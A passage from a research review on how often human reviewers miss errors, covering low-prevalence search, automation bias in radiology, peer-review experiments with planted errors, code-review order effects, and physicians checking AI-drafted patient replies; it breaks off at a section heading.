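Researchers have had some success in reducing the effect. Fleck and Mitroff reported in 2007 that most of the extra misses disappeared when people could correct their previous answer, which suggests that participants were pressing the "no" key out of habit. Van Wert, Horowitz and Wolfe later found that people still missed many rare targets in harder searches, even with this option. Short bursts of practice with many targets and full feedback worked better. They made participants more willing to report a target, and this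 lasted when targets became rare again. *Vigilance and Target Detection* describes a similar result in watching tasks. People who trained with frequent signals did better in a later test than people who trained with rare ones, whether signals in that test were frequent or rare.

How these findings apply to prose depends on what counts as an item. In the earlier example of one error per 1,000 words, about one 20-word sentence in 50 contains an error, which is rare by the standards of Wolfe's experiment. But about 63% of 1,000-word documents contain at least one error, as do more than 99% of 5,000-word documents. A reviewer who judges each sentence as she comes to it would seem to face a low-prevalence task. If she instead judges whether the whole document needs correcting, the answer is usually yes, especially for longer documents. The experiments do not show which description fits reviewers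 better.

Some kinds of error in a draft can also be rarer than others. An editor might correct clumsy phrasing on every page but come across an invented source only once a month. Correcting style often may keep her alert in general, but not necessarily to invented sources. Wolfe's participants knew what they were looking for, while errors in prose have no fixed appearance.

In Wolfe's task, the evidence was always in the image, whereas some errors in prose can be found only by checking a source. A reviewer who has looked up 50 references and found them all sound may not look up the next one, and so miss that it is invented. It is therefore plausible that rarity does at least as much damage in text review as in the laboratory, though it would do so by changing what reviewers check.

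### Trusting the machine's answer

Automation bias, which first attracted attention in aviation research, leads to two kinds of error. A pilot may follow a wrong instruction from a system or overlook a problem because the system raised no alarm.

In 2010, Parasuraman and Manzey reviewed this research together with work on complacency, in which people monitor a reliable machine too little. They argued that both come largely from where people direct their attention. When a machine is usually right and other tasks are waiting, people attend to the other tasks. Some don't check the machine's answer, and others look at contrary evidence without properly taking it in. They found the bias among experts as well as beginners, and concluded that neither training nor instructions reliably prevent it.

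*Augmentation or erosion?* (Sánchez, 2026), a review of AI and clinical reasoning, describes an early experiment on AI advice by Dratsch and colleagues. They gave 27 radiologists 50 mammograms to rate on BI-RADS, a standard scale for how suspicious a breast image looks. Each mammogram came with a rating that the radiologists believed was from a new AI system. The first ten of these ratings were correct, to establish trust, and 12 of the other 40 were wrong.

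| Radiologists' experience | Correct ratings with right advice | Correct ratings with wrong advice |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

When the advice was correct, the three groups did about equally well, so the advice hid most of the difference in skill. A manager who tested reviewers only on good drafts might likewise see no reason to prefer the experienced ones. When the advice was wrong, the very experienced radiologists did much better than the others but still gave the wrong rating more than half the time.

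The table compares wrong advice with right advice rather than with no advice, so if right advice helped the radiologists, part of the drop is the loss of that help. Sánchez adds that the AI was simulated, that no patient depended on the ratings, and that 12 errors in 40 is far more than systems in clinical use make. The study therefore shows that wrong advice can mislead radiologists, but not how often it does so at work. The high error rate does not necessarily exaggerate the problem, though, because frequent errors give people more reason to become suspicious.

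Two reviews from 2026 cover other experiments that fill some of these gaps, although none repeats the mammogram study exactly. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness* (Liu, Han and colleagues, 2026) summarises a simulation with 223 health professionals that did include a baseline. Correct advice made correct decisions much more likely, and wrong advice reduced accuracy to significantly below the baseline.

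Sánchez describes an eye-tracking study in which ten breast-screening readers from Britain's National Health Service examined 60 cases with and without AI prompts. The readers' median detection rate for cancers that the AI missed fell from 71% without the AI to 39% with it. The study was small and included unusually many AI errors, but it suggests that when a tool highlights doubtful sentences in a draft, reviewers may assume the rest are sound.

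Another trial used written advice from a language model, so it is closer to text review. All 44 participating physicians had completed a 20-hour course on AI. In one group, the advice for three of the six cases contained deliberate, clinically significant errors. These physicians reasoned less accurately than those who received unaltered advice, even though they could choose when to consult the model. This fits Parasuraman and Manzey's view that training does not prevent the bias. But the trial included no untrained physicians, so it can't show whether they would have done worse.

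People also follow bad advice from other people. In one experiment that Sánchez cites, the same wrong advice harmed physicians' diagnoses to a similar extent whether they thought it came from an AI or a human expert. An editor may therefore trust a respected colleague's draft too much. Editors can still face this problem more often with machine-written text if the machine supplies far more drafts than any colleague could.

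Of the three findings, automation bias probably applies best to prose, because it concerns what people do with an answer they have already received, and a draft is such an answer. The radiologists could see the image separately from the advice, but a doctor reading a drafted reply may have only the draft until she opens the patient's record. Liu and colleagues report that people defer more to an AI when its output is harder to verify, as one would expect from the search model when κ is large. Sánchez suggests that AI helps clinicians more in tasks such as finding growths during a colonoscopy because they can quickly inspect the place the system marks. Checking a written diagnosis can take almost as much thought as making one.

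Text reviewers might be more sceptical than the radiologists were, because their explicit task is to find fault with the draft, whereas the radiologists' task was to rate images, with the advice as an aid. But the physicians in the experiment mentioned earlier missed two thirds of the faulty replies to patients, which is a reason not to rely on that scepticism.

### When the drafts get better

When an organisation switches to a more accurate model, its reviewers see fewer errors, so they have less reason to keep searching and more reason to trust the draft. Both changes can make them miss a larger share of the errors that remain. Those errors may also be harder to find. If the new model no longer adds numbers incorrectly but still occasionally invents a source, reviewers can catch a smaller share of its errors even though they work exactly as before.

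A lower detection rate doesn't mean that more errors escape. The table applies the miss rates from Wolfe's experiment to 1,000 images. The last column shows how many targets people would have missed if rarity had made no difference.

| Images with a target | Share missed | Found | Missed | Missed at a constant 7% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 500 | 7% | 465 | 35 | 35 |
| 100 | 16% | 84 | 16 | 7 |
| 10 | 30% | 7 | 3 | 0.7 |

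When targets become 50 times rarer, people miss about a twelfth as many. They search less well, which removes part of the benefit of having fewer targets, but most of it remains. In Lijo's model, by contrast, reduced checking cancels the whole benefit of better drafts until the drafts are good enough not to need checking.

The number of faulty drafts that get past reviewers falls whenever errors become rarer by a larger factor than the miss rate rises. A small improvement in the model can therefore let more errors through. If faulty drafts drop from 100 to 80 per 1,000, but greater trust raises the share that reviewers miss from 16% to 25%, then 20 get through instead of 16. But if the new model produces fewer than 16 faulty drafts per 1,000, fewer will get through than before even if nobody reads them. This holds only for the number of errors, not the harm they do, since a few invented drug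 doses may do more harm than many wrong dates.

Breast screening offers some evidence from practice that people can benefit from a machine's help even if it sometimes misleads them. Sánchez reports a Swedish trial of 105,934 women in which readers with AI support found 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women, compared with 5.0 under standard double reading. Cancers that came to light between screening rounds were no more common with AI support, so readers found more cancers without missing more. They examined images rather than correcting drafts, but the trial measured the combined effect of the machine's help and its mistakes, which experiments with planted errors usually can't do.

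Higher volume can still cancel out the gain, as in Naito's example of the drug agency, and the low-prevalence effect makes this more likely. At the miss rates in the table, reviewers would miss 16 faulty drafts out of 1,000 drafts with a 10% error rate, and 30 out of 10,000 drafts with a 1% error rate.

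## Experiments with errors planted in long documents written by people

Experts were missing most of the errors in long documents well before language models could write such documents. Researchers have shown this by inserting errors into medical papers and sending them to peer reviewers, the specialists who advise a journal's editors on whether to publish. Peer reviewers know the subject and usually have weeks to reply. Many people who review machine-written text have neither advantage, so they need not be missing errors because a machine wrote the text.

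### What peer reviewers find

Godlee, Gale and Martyn added eight errors to a paper that the BMJ, a general medical journal, had accepted, and sent it to 420 of the journal's reviewers. Their trial, *Effect on the Quality of Peer Review of Blinding Reviewers* (1998), mainly tested whether people review better when they have to sign their reports or don't know the authors' names. Neither condition significantly changed how many errors they found. The 221 reviewers who sent a report commented on two of the eight errors on average, and none found more than five, according to *The Peer Review Process*. One group did not know it was part of an experiment, so the artificial setting probably doesn't explain the low numbers.

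A later trial at the BMJ used more errors and more reviewers. For *Effects of training on quality of peer review* (2004), Schroter, Black and colleagues took three published reports of randomised trials, removed the authors' names, changed the titles, and inserted nine major and five minor errors into each. About 600 reviewers agreed to take part. They knew the papers were part of a study and had three weeks to review each one. *Keep calm and carry on* reports that between 418 and 522 people reviewed each paper.

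In *What errors do peer reviewers detect* (Schroter, Black and colleagues, 2008), peer reviewers found an average of 2.58 of the nine major errors in the first paper, 2.71 in the second and 3.0 in the third, or 29% to 33%. The detection rate was similarly low in the experiment where physicians missed two thirds of the faulty AI-drafted replies to patients, although that experiment counted faulty drafts and this one counted errors within a paper.

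The reviewers were best at spotting biased randomisation, a flaw in the way a trial assigns patients to treatments. They were worst at spotting errors about the study's context. Reviewers have also missed some errors that can be spotted without outside knowledge. *Perceptions of Conflict of Interest Disclosures among Peer Reviewers* cites an experiment in which 68% of reviewers of a fictitious manuscript did not realise that its results failed to support its conclusions.

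Unlike someone correcting a draft before sending it, a peer reviewer needs only one fatal flaw to reject a paper. Schroter and colleagues acknowledge that some reviewers may have stopped looking once they had found enough to condemn it. The study's figures would then understate what the reviewers could have found. But early stopping can't explain all the missed errors, because the reviewers who did not recommend rejection had the most reason to keep looking, and they found fewer errors than the others. Fewer than 40% of them noticed the biased randomisation, compared with over 60% of those who recommended rejection.

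### Training

Schroter and colleagues tested training for reviewers. After the first paper, one group attended a full-day workshop, a second received a package to study at home, and a third received no training. The table gives the average number of major errors, out of nine, that each group found in the next two papers.

| Group | Second paper, two to three months after training | Third paper, about six months later |
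|---|---|---|
| Home study | 3.14 | 3.37 |
| Workshop | 2.96 | 3.18 |
| No training | 2.13 | 2.71 |

Training helped reviewers find roughly one more error in nine on the second paper. On the third paper, the difference was smaller and no longer statistically significant after Schroter and colleagues adjusted for how well reviewers did at the start. More than 80% of the trained reviewers who gave an opinion had expected their reviews to improve.

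Trained reviewers also recommended rejection more often. For the second paper, 92% of the home-study group and 84% of the workshop group did so, against 76% of the untrained group. Because all the test papers deserved rejection, these results can't show whether training improved the reviewers' judgement or only made them harsher. Harsher reviewers would also have found more errors and rejected more papers. Distinguishing the two would require including sound papers in the experiment and counting false alarms.

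Cochrane's *What are the benefits of training peer reviewers?*, a systematic review of ten trials, reports that trained reviewers found 3.25 out of nine errors and untrained reviewers found 2.7. This evidence, which the review rates as low-certainty, comes from a single trial with 418 reviewers. The numbers are so close to those in the third BMJ paper that this is almost certainly the same result, so it doesn't independently confirm that paper's finding.

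All three groups in the trial spent less time on the third paper than on the first two, yet they found slightly more errors in it. This is weak evidence that time hardly matters, because the third paper may have been easier and the weaker reviewers had dropped out. Those who reviewed only the first paper had found 2.11 errors in it on average, compared with 2.67 for those who carried on.

### Errors that nobody planted

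For *Difficulty in detecting discrepancies in a clinical trial report* (2015), Cole, Shun-Shin and colleagues used a published article on stem-cell treatment for heart failure that already contained many errors, so they didn't need to plant any. They counted only discrepancies, meaning statements or results that could not both be true. One table gave 18.1% as a share of 200 patients, which is impossible because each patient makes up 0.5%. Another gave the change from 1,546 to 1,539 as −29.3 instead of −7.

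Researchers asked 260 people, from medical students to professors, to look for discrepancies in an article's tables and figures. Together the participants and the researchers identified 39. The average participant found fewer than two, a detection rate of 4.7%, and 62% found none. Participants who had published research and spent at least the typical 20 minutes on the task found only 11.5%. Nobody noticed that the figures implied a patient with a score of −24.8 on a scale of heart-failure severity that has no negative values.

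A reader could find all these errors without outside information, but only by doing the arithmetic or comparing one number with another, and many participants apparently did neither. When Cole and colleagues asked them afterwards what they had been doing, only 30% described looking for discrepancies in both of the article's main tables. Many others had looked for possible conclusions or compared the two groups of patients, as they might when reading any paper. Staff told to "check the figures" in a machine-written report could do the same. Half the participants were medical students and all were volunteers, so professional checkers might do better, but the median among non-students was also zero.

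The detection rate in this experiment was much lower than in the peer-review trials, but participants found about the same number of errors on average.

| Document | Errors present | Average number found | Detection rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Medical paper in the 1998 trial | 8 planted | 2 | 25% |
| Three papers in the training trial | 9 major, planted | 2.6 to 3.0 | 29% to 33% |
| Stem-cell article | 39 not planted | 1.8 | 4.7% |

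One possible reason is that people feel they have done the job once they have noted two or three problems. If so, the detection rate would fall as the number of errors rose, and reviewers would miss a larger share of the errors in a long document than in a short one, even if they never tired. The comparison cannot establish this, because the three groups of readers looked for different kinds of error and the average for the stem-cell article hides a wide range, from the majority who found nothing to one person who found 26. An experiment could test the idea by planting three errors in some copies of a document and twelve in others.

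### Errors near the end

None of these experiments tested whether people miss more in the later parts of a document. The best evidence comes from software, where programmers usually review a colleague's changes before adding them to a program. The common review tools list the changed files alphabetically. In *First Come First Served*, Fregnan, Braz and colleagues (2022) tested whether what reviewers find in a file depends on its place in the list.

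The researchers wrote a code change spanning five short files and put one defect in the first file and another in the last. In the "corner case" defect, the documentation promised a 10% discount to customers at membership levels 2 to 4, but the code left out level 2. In the "missing break" defect, the code lacked a command to end one branch of a list of alternatives, so the program ran on into the next branch and charged the wrong shipping cost. About half the reviewers saw the corner case first and the missing break last, and the rest saw them in the reverse order. The researchers swapped the files by renaming them, so the order still looked alphabetical. The reviewers did not know that the code contained planted defects.

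| Defect | Found when in the first file | Found when in the last file |
|---|---|---|
| Corner case | 34 of 56 reviewers (61%) | 18 of 50 reviewers (36%) |
| Missing break | 26 of 50 reviewers (52%) | 24 of 56 reviewers (43%) |

Fregnan and colleagues report that reviewers had 64% lower odds of finding the corner case when it came last. Odds are the number of people who found the defect divided by the number who didn't, here 34 to 22, and 18 to 32 when it came last. The detection rate fell from 61% to 36%, so reviewers were about 41% less likely to find the defect, not 64%. That is still a large effect for a change with fewer than 300 lines in total.

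The difference was not statistically significant for the missing break. Fregnan and colleagues suggest that the two defects demand different kinds of effort. To find the corner case, a reviewer has to read the documentation, understand the code and notice that they disagree. A reviewer can recognise a missing break as a pattern, without working out what the code does. One participant who found it habitually looked for break commands after forgetting them in their own code.

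The explanation is plausible, but the experiment doesn't establish it. With about 50 people in each group, the results for the missing break are compatible with position having no effect and also with it having as large an effect as it had for the corner case. Reviewers found each defect less often when it was in the last file than when it was in the first. For the two defects combined, they found 60 of 106 in the first file and 42 of 106 in the last.

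### Less time or less attention

Reviewers also had the last file on screen for less time than the first, an average of 6.09 minutes compared with 8.58. The experiment therefore did not test whether people find less in the last file when they spend the same time on it. Fregnan and colleagues controlled for the total time each person spent on the review, and the effect of position remained, but this doesn't correct for how people divided their time between files.

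The search formula roughly predicts that reviewers who detect 61% of corner cases in 8.58 minutes would detect 48% in 6.09 minutes. They actually detected 36%, so the shorter time might explain about half of the fall, and fading attention or an overloaded memory the rest. However, the gap between 48% and 36% could be due to chance in a group of 50. Time on the screen is also a crude measure of reading, since the first file may stay there while a reviewer gets oriented.

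Fregnan and colleagues analysed 106 of the 372 people who opened the experiment. They excluded anyone who did not complete it, and anyone who both left no comments and spent less than ten minutes on the review. The effect of position could be larger in practice, because a person who loses patience halfway through a review at work may approve the rest unread, but would probably have dropped out of the experiment.

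After seeing the defects, 73% of participants said the file's position had made no difference to whether they found the corner case. Reviewers can't know how they would have done with the files in a different order, so an organisation can't find out whether its reviewers do worse towards the end just by asking them.

### Limits on how much to review at once

A common rule in software teams is to review no more than a few hundred lines of code at a sitting. In Fregnan's experiment, the whole change was within such a limit, and reviewers still found less in the last file. This suggests that the rule is not enough to prevent the problem, though the experiment doesn't test the rule, because everyone reviewed the same amount.

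Records of ordinary reviews contain only the defects that reviewers found, so a lower rate of reported defects in large changes is not enough to justify a limit on their size. Suppose reviewers report ten defects per 1,000 lines in small changes and five in large ones. If both kinds of change contain 20 defects per 1,000 lines, reviewers detect 50% of the defects in small changes and 25% in large ones. But large changes often include a lot of routine material, such as the same name replaced in hundreds of places. If they contain only ten defects per 1,000 lines, reviewers detect half the defects in both kinds of change.

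Even if detection really does fall, shorter sittings may not be the remedy. Breaks should help reviewers who get tired, but splitting the same hour into four sittings gives no extra time to those who rush. To tell whether fatigue or rushing is the cause, researchers would have to plant the same defects in small and large changes and control the time reviewers spend per line.

Dividing a document also makes contradictions between distant passages harder to catch. If a reviewer reads a 40-page report in four batches of ten pages and compares pages only within each batch, she compares only 180 of the 780 possible pairs of pages. Limiting how much a reviewer reads per sitting therefore suits a collection of separate letters better than a long report, unless someone also reads the report as a whole.

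### From manuscripts and code to machine-written prose

The errors in the doctored papers sat among competent, fluent passages, because the originals were good enough to publish. In this respect, the papers resemble machine-written text more than ordinary bad manuscripts do. An inexperienced author who gets the randomisation wrong may also write badly elsewhere and so alert the reviewer, but a language model's false statements usually come without such warnings.

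The errors planted in these experiments are less similar to those in AI-generated text. An expert can recognise biased randomisation from a paper's description of its methods, so the detection rate of about 30% is weak evidence of how often reviewers catch invented sources. They should catch nearly all of these if they look up every reference, and hardly any if they look up none. Reviewers can make a routine of looking up each reference or adding up each total, much like the programmer's habit of checking for break commands, but there is no such routine for noticing that a conclusion goes further than the evidence.

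The papers in the training trial also contained far more serious errors than the journal's reviewers were used to. In the baggage-screening experiments, people missed a larger share of targets when targets were rare. If the same is true of errors in text, reviewers of mostly sound drafts may do worse than the peer reviewers did. But a person who sends a letter under her own name has more reason to be thorough than an unpaid volunteer in a study.

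Reviewers' beliefs about a text's origin can make them more trusting or more suspicious. Some reviewers in the training trial discovered while searching the literature that their test paper came from a published article. Schroter and colleagues report that some of these reviewers assumed the paper must be good, while others realised that someone had tampered with it and looked harder for errors. Telling reviewers that a machine wrote a draft could likewise have either effect, depending on what they think of the machine.

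The effect of position may be stronger in prose than in code. Fregnan and colleagues cite eye-tracking research in which people read code less linearly than ordinary text. *Not One to Rule Them All* (Bouraffa, Brandt and colleagues, 2025) found that reviewers commented out of alphabetical order in 44.6% of the code changes studied. A programmer may therefore reach the last file early, while a person reading a report usually reaches the last page last. But the code experiment deliberately avoided links between the first and last files, whereas a report's conclusion often repeats claims from earlier chapters. This repetition gives an attentive reader a second chance to catch an error.

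## Experiments in which people check machine-written text

In an experiment that Joshua Biro and colleagues published in *npj Digital Medicine* in 2025, physicians edited whole machine-written drafts of replies to patients, as they would at work, and missed two thirds of the faulty ones. The researchers knew which drafts contained errors, so they could calculate a detection rate. That rate is for machine-written text, rather than for images or doctored papers.

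### Replies to patients

Twenty practising primary care physicians from 13 clinics in the Baltimore-Washington area each reviewed 18 AI-drafted replies to patients, four of which contained an error. Medical Economics' *Pros and cons of AI patient portal messages* describes the errors. One draft misspelt the name of a medicine, another gave outdated advice on COVID-19 vaccination, and a third did not treat signs of a possible blood clot as urgent. The fourth gave general advice about stomach viruses in reply to a message about a child with textbook signs of diabetic ketoacidosis, a complication of diabetes that needs urgent treatment.

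Of the 20 physicians, 13 to 15 failed to deal adequately with each error, according to the medical reference service epocrates. Only five flagged the missed ketoacidosis. The average physician missed two thirds of the errors, so about 13 must have missed each of the other three. One physician corrected all four errors, and the other 19 would each have sent at least one patient a faulty reply.

Seven to nine physicians (35% to 45%) sent each faulty draft unedited. Another four to eight edited it but left the error in. A clinic that treats edits as a sign of careful review would have counted this second group as careful.

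Afterwards, 18 of the 20 physicians said they trusted the drafts and 19 found them helpful. According to PcMED Project, 14 considered them accurate. Fifteen thought they were safe to use, but at least 14 of those 15 had left an error uncorrected.

In *Research Explores the Value of Rapid Testing of AI in Healthcare*, Biro and Ratwani offer several explanations: automation bias, complacency, the difficulty of thinking of another diagnosis after seeing one, and a tendency to be less critical of drafts that match expectations. The experiment can't show which of these mattered most. It also can't show how much the AI drafts contributed to physicians overlooking the ketoacidosis, because all 20 worked from drafts, with no comparison group writing replies from scratch.

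The researchers also suggested that people may have become less attentive because most of the drafts were sound. That seems unlikely to explain much of the result, because checking 18 short messages is a brief task, and the people in Wolfe's search experiment missed far fewer targets even when targets were much rarer than four in 18.

With 20 participants, the numbers are imprecise. If 13 physicians miss an error, the true share among similar physicians could plausibly be from 43% to 82%. The task was also a simulation in which no patient could come to harm, and serious errors were probably more common than in normal use. *Quality of Clinical Notes Created by Ambient Listening Generative AI*, a pilot study of 356 AI-drafted visit notes, reported problems rated as potentially serious in at most 6.5% of the notes, compared with 22% of Biro's drafts. Visit notes are a different kind of text,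 but if serious errors are rarer in practice, physicians may miss a larger share of them than they did in the experiment.

### Discharge documents in Kyoto

Reviewers can miss serious errors and still make a text much better. *Evaluating an LLM-assisted workflow for clinical documentation* (Takayama, Sado and colleagues, 2026) reports a pilot trial in the eye department of Kyoto University Hospital in early 2025. Seventeen physicians each wrote a discharge summary and a referral letter for six simulated patients. Eight edited drafts from a program that uses a language model to extract facts from the patient's record and put them into a template. The other nine filled in the same templates without AI. Specialists then rated the documents from 0 to 10 without being told where they came from. They also rated the program's unedited drafts.

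| Average rating | Draft edited by a physician | Physician without AI | Unedited draft |
|---|---|---|---|
| Discharge summary | 7.8 | 6.9 | 6.0 |
| Referral letter | 8.0 | 6.8 | 5.3 |

The edited drafts scored well above the unedited ones. They also scored higher than the documents physicians wrote without AI, though in the main analysis this difference was statistically significant only for the referral letters.

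Physicians with drafts finished each summary about 59 seconds faster than those without, but took 53 seconds longer on each referral letter. Neither difference was statistically significant. Takayama and colleagues suggest that the letters took longer because they vary more, so physicians have to rework a rigid template to suit their own style. Dartmouth's *AI Mistakes Can Cost Doctors Time When Writing to Patients* (2026) describes a large study of a patient portal in which errors and unnecessary details in the drafts gave physicians more to edit.

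The specialists in the Kyoto trial rated hallucinations (statements that are false or have no basis in the record) and possible harm on scales, rather than counting the errors left after review. A clear, well-organised letter might therefore score highly overall even if it named the wrong eye. The unedited drafts did about as well as the physicians' own documents on possible harm but had lower overall ratings, so much of the difference in overall quality must have come from other things, such as wording or completeness.

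Only one specialist rated each case, so the trial can't show whether another would have agreed. The specialists correctly guessed the origin of 76% of the summaries written without AI and 60% of the edited ones, so their opinions of AI could have influenced the ratings. The department had helped develop the program.

These results are compatible with Biro's, because a physician who improves ten sentences but overlooks one dangerous omission has still produced a better document, and a specialist who rates it as a whole will probably rate it higher. The Kyoto physicians also had better conditions than a doctor answering messages. They had the patient's record to work from and spent about six and a half minutes on each summary, including the time to generate the draft, whereas a primary care doctor may have 36 seconds per message.

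### Which errors people catch

Biro's four errors differ in what a reviewer needs to find them. Anyone who knows the medicine's name can see that it is misspelt. The vaccination advice looks wrong only to someone who knows or looks up the current guidance, and a reviewer has to notice that a warning about ketoacidosis is missing. Physicians missed all four errors at similar rates, but with 20 participants and one or two examples of each kind of error, the experiment could have detected only a very large difference.

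In *Large Language Model Assistant for Emergency Department Discharge Documentation*, reviewers did much better at catching an invented passage. One AI draft described a splint and a dressing that nobody had applied. Five of the six physicians who worked from the draft removed the passage, and only the least experienced left it in. The passage was easy to check because it named a specific event. One passage and six physicians give only a rough idea of how often reviewers catch inventions.

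The same study found omissions in six of 50 drafts. To see whether they mattered, the researchers checked the notes physicians had written by hand for the same cases, and 21 of 36 left out the same item. The researchers concluded that most of the missing details were unimportant. That may be right, since an omission is an error only if the person responsible would have wanted the item included. But physicians may also forget important things when they write by hand, and their notes alone can't show whether they left an item out deliberately or forgot it.

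Biro and Ratwani describe a simulation in which omissions were also the most common error. It tested software that listens to a consultation and drafts the medical note. Pairs of people read 11 scripts of real consultations aloud, one as the physician and one as the patient. Two products drafted 44 notes, in which the researchers report 127 errors. According to *Accuracy and Safety of AI-Enabled Scribe Technology*, the medical residents who had played the physicians checked the notes for errors, so the count doesn't show what share they missed.

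The true number of omissions may have been higher, because *For the record*, a review of research on such software, points out that omissions can be especially hard to find. The residents had an advantage because they had just read the whole conversation aloud. Someone who was not in the room would be less likely to notice that the note left out an allergy.

If reviewers are better at removing inventions than at filling gaps, omissions will make up a larger share of the errors after review than before. In the pilot study of 356 visit notes, 64 notes had omissions and 41 had hallucinations. Suppose reviewers dealt with five sixths of the hallucinations, as in the emergency department, and a quarter of the omissions, as with the ketoacidosis. About seven notes would still have hallucinations and 48 would still have omissions. These figures are only illustrative, because the rates come from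 different experiments with very few errors. They suggest that a reviewer who has deleted several invented statements should not assume that the text is complete.

### A wrong grade from a machine or a colleague

None of these experiments shows whether people would have checked a colleague's draft more carefully. In *Why do experts miss AI's errors?*, Goulas, Megalokonomou and Sotirakopoulos (2026) tested the effect of the source directly, but with grades rather than prose. They showed 1,339 Greek teachers a student's exercise and a proposed grade of five out of ten. Some teachers read that a colleague had given the grade, and others that an AI system had.

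The proposed grade of five was always wrong. Teachers could easily work out the fair grade from a list showing which of the student's five answers were correct. For some teachers the fair grade was eight, so five was too harsh, and for others it was two, so five was too generous. The table shows how far the teachers' own grades were from the fair one on average, using figures from the technology site Silicon Canals.

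| Proposed grade | Distance when a colleague gave it | Distance when AI gave it |
|---|---|---|
| Too harsh (5 instead of 8) | 1.38 points | 1.58 points |
| Too generous (5 instead of 2) | 1.93 points | 1.81 points |

Teachers corrected the harsh grade less when they thought it came from AI. Goulas and colleagues estimate a 22% difference using a statistical model with control variables, while the plain averages differ by about 14%. For the generous grade, the source made no statistically significant difference.

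The error under the colleague's label matters at least as much. Teachers who thought a colleague had set the harsh grade still ended up 1.4 points from the fair one, even though all the information they needed was on the screen. Most of the error therefore had nothing to do with AI.

Goulas and colleagues think teachers took the AI's harsh grading as a sign of competence. Teachers who saw the harsh grade rated the AI's ability closer to a colleague's than teachers who saw the generous grade did. However, the teachers gave these ratings after choosing their own grades, so those who had left the AI's grade unchanged may have rated the AI favorably to justify their decision.

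The teachers were sceptical of AI in general, averaging about −1 on a scale from −5 to +5 when asked how willing they were to let it grade students. Dolan (2026), in *Teachers say they distrust AI but still accept its harsh grading mistakes*, quotes Megalokonomou as saying that distrust "didn't make them more vigilant". The physicians in Biro's study, by contrast, said they trusted the drafts. Asking reviewers how much they trust AI therefore reveals little about how well they check its work.

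The teachers did not have to search for the error, so the experiment measured only their willingness to overrule someone. A person reviewing prose has to notice a problem before deciding whether to overrule the draft. The effect of harshness might carry over to drafts that seem strict or cautious, such as a reply that sends a patient to hospital unnecessarily. But reassuring drafts can also mislead people, as the reply about stomach viruses did.

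Labels may not make readers of prose more cautious either. *Labeling Messages as AI-Generated Does Not Reduce Their Persuasive Effects* (2025) reports that messages were just as persuasive when they were labeled as AI-generated. However, its participants were not asked to look for errors in the messages.

### Does fluent prose hide errors?

A common explanation for missed errors is that language models write too well. *Ignore the Writing* (Kostakos, 2026), an opinion piece about scientific peer review that presents no data, argues that reviewers used to take clear prose as a sign of clear thinking, but that good writing no longer separates good work from bad now that anyone can generate polished text. Sánchez considers it plausible that fluent, confident language makes people rely on AI more, but found no study that tested this directly.

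Suppose employees write 1,000 drafts, of which 100 contain an error. Half of the drafts with errors are badly written, compared with a tenth of the rest. That makes 140 badly written drafts, and 36% of them contain an error, compared with about 6% of the 860 well-written drafts. A reviewer with little time can concentrate on the badly written ones.

Now suppose a language model writes all 1,000 drafts well, and 100 still contain an error. The reviewer can no longer tell from the writing which drafts need the most checking. If she still assumes that only 6% of well-written drafts are faulty, she will also check too little. In Lijo's model, a reviewer who underestimates the error rate by this much lets through about 1.7 times as many errors as one who knows the true rate, provided she still does some checking. Telling her that good prose is no longer a sign of accuracy could keep her from checking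 too little, but it wouldn't help her decide which drafts to check first.

There is some evidence that AI-generated text can be more readable than human writing without being more accurate. *A systematic review of early evidence on generative AI for drafting responses* describes a test by Kaur and colleagues in which health professionals rated GPT-3.5's replies to patients as significantly more readable than doctors' replies, but not significantly more accurate. The test included only 20 replies, so it could have missed a real difference in accuracy.

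Reviewers also seem to do well when errors disrupt the text. *For the record* cites research in which human review reduced clinically significant errors in notes produced by speech recognition from 63.6% to 7.8%. Speech recognition often replaces a word with a similar-sounding one that makes no sense in the sentence, which alerts the reader. That would fit the fluency argument, but the reviewers may also have had more time than Biro's physicians, or remembered better what the speaker had said.

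Other results suggest that fluency shouldn't be given too much weight. About 13 of Biro's 20 physicians failed to correct a misspelt medicine, which is a flaw on the surface of the text. The BMJ peer reviewers missed around 70% of the major errors in fluent papers written by people. If good prose makes errors harder to notice, it seems to do so whether a person or a machine wrote it. A direct test would be to put the same errors into polished and clumsy versions of a text, and to tell some readers that a person wrote it and others that a machine did.

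### Reviewers who keep their own judgement

People do not always follow a machine's suggestions. *An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions* (Tao, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) reports a trial with 2,069 patients and 111 specialists at two Chinese medical centres. Two thirds of the patients first talked to a chatbot, which wrote the specialist a report containing a preliminary diagnosis and suggested tests. The specialists spent an average of 15 seconds reading each report before seeing the patient.

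Tao and colleagues used a statistical classifier to try to tell the specialists' notes on patients with a chatbot report from their notes on patients without one, and did little better than chance. The two sets of notes should have differed if the specialists had simply adopted the chatbot's text. They call the result "compelling evidence against the direct adoption" of that text.

The trial provides only weak evidence about whether the specialists copied the reports. The reports and the specialists' notes agreed on the diagnosis in two thirds of the cases, and in most of the rest the notes had no diagnosis to compare. If the reports usually contained what the specialists would have written anyway, copying would be undetectable. Only wrong reports could reveal it, and the trial did not deliberately include any. The specialists probably relied on the reports for something, since their consultations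 were 29% shorter.

However, they had a good safeguard because they questioned the patient themselves after reading the report. A doctor who approves a drafted reply often does so without questioning the patient. The trial is therefore more relevant to people who gather their own evidence than to people who correct a text.

Experts can also trust a machine too little. Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues (2026) found in *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence* that radiologists gave AI predictions less weight than they should have. On average, the predictions did not improve the radiologists' performance, but information about the patient's background did. In the mammogram experiment, by contrast, wrong AI ratings misled even very experienced radiologists, so automation bias depends on the circumstances.

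Someone answering a patient can discard the AI's draft and write her own reply, much as a radiologist can ignore a prediction and look at the image. Health professionals often do something like this. *Utilization of Generative AI-drafted Responses for Managing Patient-Provider Communication* (2025) examined the records of 75 health professionals in New York City, who used only 19.4% of the AI's drafts. Ignoring a draft keeps its errors from reaching the patient, so the risk to patients depends on which drafts health professionals use as well as on how well they check them. They presumably choose drafts that look right at a glance, as the reply about stomach viruses may well have done.

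## Experiments that vary the length of the text or the number of items

Because Biro gave every physician the same 18 short messages, the experiment can't show whether they would have missed more errors in longer messages or in a longer queue. Only one published experiment appears to compare how well people catch planted errors in AI-generated texts of different lengths, and its longest text has 150 words. No published experiment appears to give some reviewers more drafts than others to check in the same time.

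### Answers of 42 to 150 words

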